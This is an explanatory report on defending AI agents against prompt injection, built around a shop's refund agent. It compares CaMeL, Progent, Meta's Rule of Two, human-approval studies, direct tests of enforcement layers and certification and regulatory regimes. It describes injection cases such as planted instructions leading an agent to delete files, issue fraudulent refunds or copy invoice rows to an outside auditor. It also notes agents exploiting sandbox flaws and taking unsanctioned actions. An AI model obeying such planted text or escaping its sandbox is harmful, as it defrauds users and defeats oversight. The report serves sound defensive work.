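Progent lets the model read untrusted text and then checks its proposed actions, while CaMeL keeps that text away from the model that plans the steps. Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a short example to explain how it works.

A user wants to tell Bob about a meeting at 3pm, and Bob's address is somewhere in a chat channel. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends him the message. A second, quarantined model reads the channel and returns an address. It has no tools and cannot communicate with the planner. If someone has planted an instruction in the channel to delete the user's files, the files are not deleted, because the program has no step for that.

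The attacker can still get the quarantined model to return the wrong address. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks these records and allows or denies the call. For example, a policy could block messages to any address that came from untrusted text.

For the refund agent, the planner would work from the shop's standing instructions and never see a customer's email. The quarantined model would extract an order number and a reason, and the policy would require the amount and the card to come from the shop's database. An injected instruction could then change the order number or the reason, but not where the money goes. CaMeL would not help against a customer who lies about a broken kettle, because a false reason would reach the program the same way as a true one.

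CaMeL applies its policies to one call at a time, while the program is running. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check on the whole program before it starts, so a rule can require one step to come before another. For example, the shop could require a check of the photograph before every refund. If a program breaks the rule, the checker returns the offending sequence of steps and the planner tries again.

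Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that it blocked every injection of the kind it is designed to stop. It used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. CaMeL's developers showed that information can leak through side channels, for example when an attacker causes an error whose occurrence reveals a private fact.

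### Tasks that the agent cannot plan in advance

AgentDojo suits CaMeL because an agent can plan nearly all of the benchmark's tasks from the user's request. Only six of the 97 tasks depend on something the agent learns along the way, according to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). *AgentDyn* introduces 60 tasks that all depend on such information, for example a purchase where the agent reads on the checkout page that it must log in first. CaMeL completed none of these 60 tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison, and no attacks against it succeeded.

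Progent can revise its policy, but a GPT-4o agent using it completed only 6.67% of the tasks, compared with 53.33% for the undefended agent. Li and colleagues found that Progent struggled to assign the right permissions among many tools, and that its errors built up until it had blocked almost everything the agent needed. With DRIFT, a competing system developed by some of the same researchers, the agent completed 30%.

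The cost of the two systems varies widely between tests:

| Test | Agent's model | No defence | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL's developers, AgentDojo | o3 | 84% | not tested | 77% |
| Ma and colleagues, AutoDojo | GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 63.2% | 26.3% |
| Narisetty and colleagues, AgentDojo | Qwen2.5-7B | 45.2% | 27.1% | not tested |
| Li and colleagues, AgentDyn | GPT-4o | 53.3% | 6.7% | 0% |

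The rows are not directly comparable because the models, tasks and attack conditions differ. The results are still good reason for a vendor to test either system on the vendor's own tasks before relying on a published figure. Refunds follow a fixed procedure, so they should be easier to plan than AgentDyn's shopping tasks.

Planning is even harder for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to these agents by having the planner prepare for many possible screens. Its plans average 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches on AgentDojo. These studies cover research prototypes and benchmarks, and it is unclear whether any company was using CaMeL in a live product in 2026.

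### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

A vendor can also reduce the risk by giving the agent fewer capabilities. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limits an agent to at most two of three capabilities in a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and changing something or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, through human approval or another reliable check.

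Willison's lethal trifecta inspired the rule, but Meta's third capability includes changing things as well as sending data out. The rule, unlike the trifecta, therefore covers the fraudulent refund.

The refund agent has all three capabilities. It cannot give up the first, because its customers are strangers, or the second, because it needs the payment system. Under Meta's rule, an employee would therefore have to approve each refund, or the shop would need another reliable way to validate it. A cap does not meet that requirement, because it limits the money lost to wrong refunds without identifying them.

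One objection to the rule is that many useful agents need all three capabilities. One person can easily approve 12 refunds a day, but a large retailer with 5,000 would need many people to do it. Meta concedes that the rule suits some sought-after uses poorly, such as background processes where human approval would be disruptive or ineffective. The rule also lets an agent change capabilities during a session. For example, an agent could browse the web and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

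The rule is more useful for finding designs that need extra protection than for deciding which ones to ban. A shop that lets its agent refund small amounts unsupervised breaks the rule, but this may still be sensible if the shop can absorb a loss of £1,000 a day. Meta warns that an agent can also satisfy the rule and still fail, for instance when a user blindly confirms a warning.

### Approvals from habit

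Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. That rate alone is weak evidence that users are careless, because most requests are harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do pay attention to some decisions.

The experiment with paid testers is better evidence, because Anthropic knew which command they should have refused. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic used the comparison to justify replacing manual approval with auto mode, and the testers, who were not working on their own projects, may have cared less about the damage than an owner would. Even so, a vendor that lists human approval as a control should not assume that employees will notice a bad request.

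People seem to approve fewer unsafe requests when they have better information. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests. Those who saw a short description of the action approved 55% of the unsafe requests. The share fell to 43.3% when the approval prompt included the exact details of the call, and to 32.5% with the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps. A fourth group saw the same facts arranged around the action's consequence and approved 24.2%.

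The difference between the last two groups could be due to chance. The third and fourth groups also took longer over each decision, with medians of 33 to 39 seconds compared with 16 for the first. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, so the volunteers had more reason to be suspicious than an employee who might see one fraudulent refund in a thousand.

Permission prompts often give users very little information about what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever code is in the script. User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it analysed. In 80 of those 105, the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping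 reviews under time pressure.

Users also approve some actions in advance, so they aren't asked about them later. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written their own rule to allow certain shell commands. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python program, which is practically permission to do anything.

The shop could require an employee's approval only for refunds above the cap and for customers with several recent claims. The employee should see "this will be the customer's fourth refund this month, £180 in total", not just an order number and two buttons.

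### Harm within the limits

A fraudulent £45 refund to the original card can pass every automatic check. The caps limit how often this happens, but only better evidence about the order can prevent it. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that use only permitted actions from Progent's scope, such as getting a shopping agent to favour one product over another when the user's request permits both. They also exclude attacks that affect only the agent's text.

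Several permitted actions can also together have a forbidden result. In a case that Hossain and colleagues describe, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an external auditor. A planted instruction gets the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, so only someone who knows what went into the file can see the problem.

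Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks this. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and when they let it block actions, the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

Mistakes in the policy are another weakness. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because its guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and people make errors when they write rules by hand. Progent applies an organisation's fixed rules first and checks the task's own policy only if those rules do not settle the matter. If the shop's fixed rule says "allow refunds up to £50", Progent would therefore approve any refund up to that amount, even one that the task's policy would block. The shop should write "forbid refunds above £50" instead. The two rules sound alike, and testing only a £51 refund would not reveal the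 difference.

### Testing a limit by attempting forbidden actions

An auditor who sends malicious emails to the refund agent is testing the model and the limits together. If no fraudulent refund goes through, the model may have ignored the emails and never triggered the cap. To test the cap itself, the auditor should submit the forbidden tool call directly, without going through the model.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) uses this method in what it calls a compromised-model evaluation. Its test software inserts the attacker's tool call into the agent's loop, as if the model had already followed the attacker's instructions, and records whether the enforcement layer blocks the call. The result therefore depends much more on the software around the model than on which model the agent uses.

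For the refund agent, the auditor could work in a copy of the live system with test money and attempt the following:

- a refund of £50, which should succeed, and one of £50.01, which should fail
- a 21st refund in one day, then several at the same moment when only one remains
- refunds through two copies of the agent, and on either side of midnight
- a refund on another customer's order, and one to a different card
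- a call to a tool that is not on the allow-list, and a connection to an unlisted address
- a payment with an expired key, and a change to the agent's own limits
- an approved refund whose amount changes after the employee has seen it

The auditor should also switch off the policy software and try an ordinary refund. If the payment goes through, an attacker who can crash or overload that software can remove the limits. The evidence for every attempt should include the payment service's records as well as the error message.

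These tests need few repetitions, because ordinary software responds consistently. One refused refund of £50.01 is better evidence about the cap than hundreds of failed attack emails. The auditor should repeat tests of simultaneous requests many times, though, because their outcome depends on timing. An assessor can include all of these tests under AIUC-1's requirement for outside testing of tool calls.

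Human approval needs a different test because employees do not behave like software. With the shop's permission, the auditor can mix fake requests that should be refused into the normal queue, spread over several weeks and at busy times of day. If the auditor adds 20 fake requests and employees refuse them all, the rate at which employees approve bad requests could still be as high as about 14% (the 95% upper confidence bound).

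## What governments and other certifiers require

Few rules require a vendor to run tests like these on its agent. Certifiers other than the AICPA and AIUC publish requirements for AI systems, governments have issued advice on agents, and two laws impose security or audit duties on AI companies. None of the texts compared here legally requires an ordinary shop to test its refund agent with simulated attacks.

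HITRUST, a US organisation that certifies companies' information security, offers a certification for AI security. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is the international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) explain how to audit against the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of safeguards. NIST runs an AI Agent Standards Initiative and has proposed adapting its general security controls to agents.

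The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance issued in May by six security agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) added interim advice in a blog post on 20 August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

The table lists two laws, the EU AI Act and Illinois SB 315, and includes SOC 2 and AIUC-1 for comparison. Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. From 2028, the Illinois law requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models.

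| Text | Must someone attack the system? | Must inputs be filtered? | Must actions be limited? | Is it binding? | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | No; penetration testing is optional | If the vendor lists it as a control | Access rights, yes; payment caps if listed | No | Vendor's described system |
| AIUC-1 | Yes, quarterly; outsiders must test tool calls | Apparently optional | Yes | No | Agent |
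| HITRUST testing requirement | Yes, by "the organization", before new models or infrastructure and at least annually | Outside this requirement | Outside this requirement | Only for companies seeking certification | AI system |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No; the organisation chooses its tests | No specific rule | No specific rule | No | Organisation |
| AI Controls Matrix (Cloud Security Alliance) | Regular red-teaming, no interval; independent assessment annually | Yes, "as necessary" | Yes, "security boundaries" | No | Model provider, in this edition |
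| NIST control catalogue, basis for agent overlays | Includes penetration testing at an interval the organisation sets | Includes input checks | Includes least privilege | Not for private companies in general | Agent systems, in two proposed overlays |
| Joint guidance (Australian Signals Directorate) | Recommends regular red-teaming, no interval | Recommended | Recommended, with checks on every request | No | Agent and its operator |
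| UK interim advice | Recommends regular checks of isolation settings | Warns against relying on built-in safeguards alone | Recommended | No | Organisations building or running agents |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | No fixed test | Measures against manipulated inputs, "where appropriate" | No fixed limit | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | High-risk AI system, through its provider |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audit of the developer | Not for a deployer's agent | Not for a deployer's agent | Yes, audits from 2028 | Large frontier developer |

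### HITRUST's annual test

HITRUST requires companies to carry out security assessments, such as AI red-teaming or penetration testing, before deploying a new model and before deploying new or significantly modified infrastructure. Companies must also repeat the assessments at least once a year and act on the results.

If the refund agent's vendor switches to a new model in March, it has to test the agent before the release. The vendor's own staff can run the test, because HITRUST says "the organization" performs the assessment. If the vendor rewrites the system prompt in April, neither of HITRUST's triggers clearly applies, and the next test could be almost a year away. If a change weakens the agent at a random point in the cycle, the wait for the next test averages six months with annual testing and about six weeks with quarterly testing.

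The assessments must consider threats specific to AI. HITRUST's examples are data poisoning and model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers. Neither attack would make an agent issue a refund to a stranger. HITRUST lists OWASP's advice on prompt injection among the sources that discuss this requirement, so an assessor has grounds to ask about prompt injection, but a vendor could point out that the requirement doesn't mention it.

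To check compliance, the assessor samples the company's test reports and confirms that the tests were on time and led to repairs. The assessor also looks for a policy, a procedure and measurements of how well the company follows them. HITRUST's scoring gives some credit for unwritten policies. The requirement sets no minimum number of attempts and no acceptable success rate, so an assessor could accept a weak test that the company ran on time.

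HITRUST adds this requirement to every assessment that includes its "Security for AI systems" factor, so a shop whose vendor offers a HITRUST certificate should check whether the assessment included that factor.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the organisation

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate concerns how an organisation manages AI. The certifying body checks, for example, whether the organisation has an AI policy, assesses risks, assigns responsibilities and reviews its own performance. The standard lists controls, and the organisation can omit any it considers unnecessary if it explains why.

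One control requires the organisation to define how it verifies and validates its AI systems. The refund agent's vendor could choose quarterly attacks by an outside firm, or it could run 50 honest customers' emails through the agent and count the correct refunds. Both are ways of validating a system, so the auditor would have a reason to object to the second only if the vendor's risk assessment provided one.

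HITRUST maps its testing requirement to ISO/IEC 42001's clause on operations, so attack tests fit within the standard even though it does not prescribe them. A certificate is still useful to the shop, because a vendor that keeps an inventory of its AI systems and assigns each one an owner is more likely to notice that its supplier has changed the model. For evidence about the agent itself, the shop could ask for the vendor's risk assessment and check whether it covers prompt injection.

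### The AI Controls Matrix

The AI Controls Matrix is more specific about filters. Control AIS-09 requires a company to validate, filter, modify or block inputs as necessary to guard against adversarial patterns. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to check that the safeguards cover several languages, images and manipulated tokens. It also tells them to confirm that the company regularly red-teams its model, uses the findings to improve the safeguards, and measures how well the safeguards work.

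An auditor who follows these instructions will learn much more than she would from AIUC-1's typical screenshot. But the Alliance does not specify which error rates to measure or what levels are acceptable, and it advises auditors to use professional judgement.

The matrix also requires independent assessments at least annually. The Alliance suggests reports such as SOC 2 Type II, ISO 27001 (a general information security standard) and ISO/IEC 42001 as evidence. A company can obtain any of these without an outsider attacking its model, so it could use its own staff for red-teaming. A buyer who sees that the company has annual independent assessments and regular red-teaming might wrongly assume that independent testers did the red-teaming.

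Control AIS-11 is a single short instruction to establish security boundaries for agents. In the edition for model providers, the auditor first determines whether the model supports actions such as calling other software, then inspects its internal safety mechanisms, such as refusals and output filtering. The Alliance describes these mechanisms as the first line of boundary enforcement.

That is a reasonable way to audit a company that only supplies a model, since the company does not control the software its customers build. But a model's refusals offer little protection against fraudulent refunds, and the vendor that built the agent is responsible for the £50 cap. The shop therefore also needs an assessment of that vendor, even if the model's developer did well on AIS-11.

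### NIST's agent standards

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026 to encourage industry standards, shared protocols and research on agents' security and identity. The initiative is a programme of work, so it has no requirements for vendors to meet.

In August 2025 NIST proposed five control overlays for AI, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. An overlay selects controls from SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies use, and adapts them to a particular kind of system. These overlays could eventually give auditors more to test.

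The catalogue already has controls for penetration testing at a frequency the organisation sets (CA-8), input checks (SI-10) and least privilege (AC-6). None was written for language models. To meet SI-10, a vendor might check that an order number has eight digits, but this would not stop an agent from following instructions in a delivery note. An overlay could specify that the vendor should treat the note as untrusted and test what happens when it contains instructions.

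The 2025 proposal was a plan for overlays, which NIST develops through public drafts. If a vendor claims to follow NIST's agent overlays, the shop should ask which document the vendor means, whether it is a draft, and who checked that the vendor follows it.

### The joint guidance of May 2026

The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. A refund agent with a £50 cap might count as low-risk, but its task is harder to call non-sensitive because it has access to customers' names and addresses. A shop that followed the advice strictly might not deploy the agent.

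One of the guidance's scenarios resembles the shop's situation. A company uses an agent to sort customer support tickets and adds a third-party scheduling component without properly reviewing its access. An attacker takes over the component. Because the agent relies on permissions that the software checked at start-up, the attacker can reach account-management functions, then move on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

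The agencies therefore recommend that a central policy service verify identity and authorisation for every request. If the shop withdrew the agent's refund permission at noon, a system that checked permissions only at 9 a.m. would keep paying refunds. The agencies also advise operators to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges and to use temporary credentials for high-impact actions.

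The agencies recommend that people approve high-impact actions before the agent takes them, and that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval. They also recommend injection filters, but say that input controls only partly mitigate common risks, which is consistent with the results of adaptive attacks on filters.

The agencies recommend red-teaming before deployment and regular exercises that test agents' behaviour. Testers should try to get past filters, monitors and human approval. They should also sample several responses to the same prompt, which would help reveal an attack that works only occasionally. The agencies do not say how often to repeat the exercises or whether outsiders should run them, although they separately recommend regular third-party reviews of systems with high privileges.

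They also write that existing evaluations can miss critical problems, making reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". This is a strong reason to follow their advice on permissions even when an agent has done well in a test.

The agencies suggest having a second agent check new tasks against policy before execution. If that agent runs on a similar model, the same injection might work on both. The guidance lists this check as one of several layers of protection, and the check should not replace a fixed limit.

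The guidance is voluntary, and its disclaimer describes the material as general, but a buyer can make parts of it binding by contract. The shop could require its vendor to check every refund against current permissions, have an outside firm attack the agent twice a year, and report the results. An auditor could then check whether the vendor kept these specific promises, including how often the agent is tested and by whom, which the guidance doesn't specify.

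### The UK's interim advice

The NCSC issued its August advice after AI models took unsanctioned actions, in some cases on the open internet. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said in a statement that detecting an incident afterwards would not be enough and called for real-time oversight.

SC Media UK reports that the NCSC wants organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs, consider how attackers might misuse its prompts and tools, and avoid relying only on safeguards built into the model. For higher-risk uses, the NCSC advises sandboxes, networks that allow only pre-approved connections, short-lived credentials and a way to halt the agent immediately.

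The advice also ranks levels of isolation, from sharing a machine with other workloads to running on dedicated hardware, according to DIGIT. The NCSC recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks of their configuration, because an agent might find and exploit a flaw in its sandbox. Dedicated hardware would probably be excessive for the refund agent, since it would not prevent a wrongful payment through an approved tool.

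ICAEW, the professional body for accountants in England and Wales, says in its *Cyber roundup* that human vigilance matters more than technical barriers when agents are more capable. In Anthropic's experiment, most of the paid testers approved a dangerous command, which gives reason to doubt this.

The NCSC intends to replace the blog post with formal guidance, so an auditor who refers to the post should record the date of the version used. The post creates no legal duty. In October the UK government promised to consider stronger protections against AI threats, including the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, told ITPro that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

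### Article 15 and Illinois SB 315

Neither Article 15 nor SB 315 imposes its requirements on a company that merely deploys an agent.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make them resilient against outsiders who exploit their weaknesses to change their use, outputs or performance. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Where appropriate, the system must have measures against poisoned training data and against inputs designed to make the model err. Prompt injection plausibly falls within that wording, although the Act does not name it.

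The Act does not specify how many attacks a system must be tested against under Article 15, or the maximum share that may succeed. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, providers can assess their own compliance without an outside body. Article 55 expressly requires adversarial testing, but only from developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the most capable class of model.

A company that deploys a high-risk system has separate duties under Article 26. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs. It does not have to test the system by attacking it. A deployer can become the provider and take on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, modifies it substantially, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

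Refunds are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the shop's agent would probably fall outside Article 15 even if the shop had built it. Article 15 would probably cover an agent that decides whether a person qualifies for a loan, because the list includes assessing creditworthiness.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July (National Law Review, July 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. A certificate from 2026 that cites Article 15 therefore refers to duties that do not yet apply.

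SB 315 is stricter about independence because someone other than the developer must carry out the annual audit. But the audit covers the developer, so the auditor would have no reason to examine the shop's system prompt, its refund tool or the £50 cap. If the refund agent runs on a large developer's model, the shop may still benefit indirectly from better practices at the developer.

### NCC Group's assessment of the FIOR gateway

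A vendor may also offer evidence about a security product it has placed in front of its agents. Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* describes a November 2026 assessment of one such product. FIOR, a UK company founded in 2025, sells a gateway that identifies AI agents and blocks actions that break their rules. The security firm NCC Group assessed the gateway against 72 claims and found none unmet and one in doubt.

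FIOR's gateway gives each agent a digital certificate tied to the hardware it runs on. The certificate contains the agent's limits, and the gateway supports at least 45 kinds of limit, covering scope, rate, time and network. The gateway checks each action an agent requests against those limits, the organisation's policy and a list of approved models and tools. It blocks requests that fail and adds every action to a signed log. In the shop's case, the gateway would sit between the refund agent and the payment service.

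NCC Group worked under the NCSC's Cyber Resilience Testing scheme. It says it was one of three laboratories accredited when the scheme launched in July 2025 (NCC Group, 2025). The laboratories, not the NCSC, carry out the assessments by reviewing evidence from the product's maker and grading each claim as met, unmet, in doubt or dependent on an assumption. FIOR's report contains no assumptions, which leaves 71 claims met.

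The first version of the NCSC's *Product Cyber Resilience Testing (CRT) Assurance Principles and Claims* (2025) contains 70 claims setting out what assessors look for. They cover how the maker develops the software, protects the systems that build it, distributes updates, supports customers and designs the product. The NCSC reviews the list annually, and BSI's *Inside the NCSC's Cyber Resilience Testing (CRT)* notes that claims can be modified for a particular product. Either practice might explain FIOR's two extra claims.

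Several of these claims matter a great deal for a gateway that enforces limits:

- The product verifies its software when loading it, which makes it harder to run a copy that an attacker has altered.
- It verifies remote management commands before acting on them, so an outsider should not be able to raise the refund cap by sending a forged command.
- Administrators need more than a password to log in.
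- The product protects its logs against alteration, so an investigator can put more trust in the record of a disputed refund.

This evidence is valuable because many agents may depend on one gateway, and an attacker who took control of it could remove the limits on all of them at once. A shop has more reason to trust a gateway if its maker has shown an accredited laboratory how it manages updates and passwords.

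The doubtful claim is that disabled people can install, use and maintain the gateway securely. NCC Group was not satisfied that FIOR had shown this, and recommended further testing. Accessibility affects security because an administrator who cannot read a warning may leave the product badly configured, but the finding is not evidence that an agent can get past the gateway.

### What the FIOR result leaves open

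The NCSC says that the scheme does not assess how well a product performs its intended function, "security or otherwise". The gateway's function is to block unauthorised actions, so NCC Group's result does not show whether the gateway blocks every forbidden refund.

"72 claims, none unmet" is a different kind of result from "720 attacks, none successful". A claim is a statement about the product or its maker, such as that a test plan exists, and assessors may check it by reading documents or interviewing staff. None of the 70 claims in the NCSC's first version mentions AI agents or prompt injection. One requires the software to validate the data it receives, but a correctly formatted request for a fraudulent refund could pass that check.

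The scheme also focuses on attackers who use common methods against a product's public connections. An attacker can avoid attacking the gateway directly by emailing the shop and persuading its agent to send the gateway a properly signed request. The signature proves which agent made the request, but it doesn't prove that the customer is entitled to the money.

An auditor would test whether the gateway enforces the shop's limits by sending it forbidden requests directly, as in the test of a £50.01 refund. She would first need to confirm that the gateway can limit amounts of money, since Biometric Update does not expressly include them in its list of limits. She would also check that the agent has no other route to the payment service, such as a second key in its software, that would let it bypass the gateway.

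The shop still has to set the right policy. If someone enters a refund cap of £500 instead of £50, even a gateway that works perfectly will allow a £400 refund. The assessment also doesn't measure how susceptible the agent is to prompt injection. Two vendors using the same gateway could show the shop the same report, even if one vendor's model resists most planted instructions and the other's follows nearly all of them.

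Products that complete the process may carry the label "NCSC CRTF – Cyber Resilience Assessed". The scheme issues no certificate and, as BSI explains, deliberately sets no minimum level, though a buyer could easily mistake the label for a pass mark. A product could complete an assessment with several claims unmet, so the buyer has to read the assessment report.

The report covers only version 26.2 of the gateway, and later releases need a new assessment. NCC Group dated the report 9 November, three days before FIOR released that version, so a careful buyer would ask whether the assessors examined the final build. FIOR says that no information leaves the customer's organisation, but the report documents outgoing connections to a FIOR-hosted control service without specifying what they carry. The shop should ask FIOR what data these connections transmit and whether anyone could use them to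 change a refund limit.
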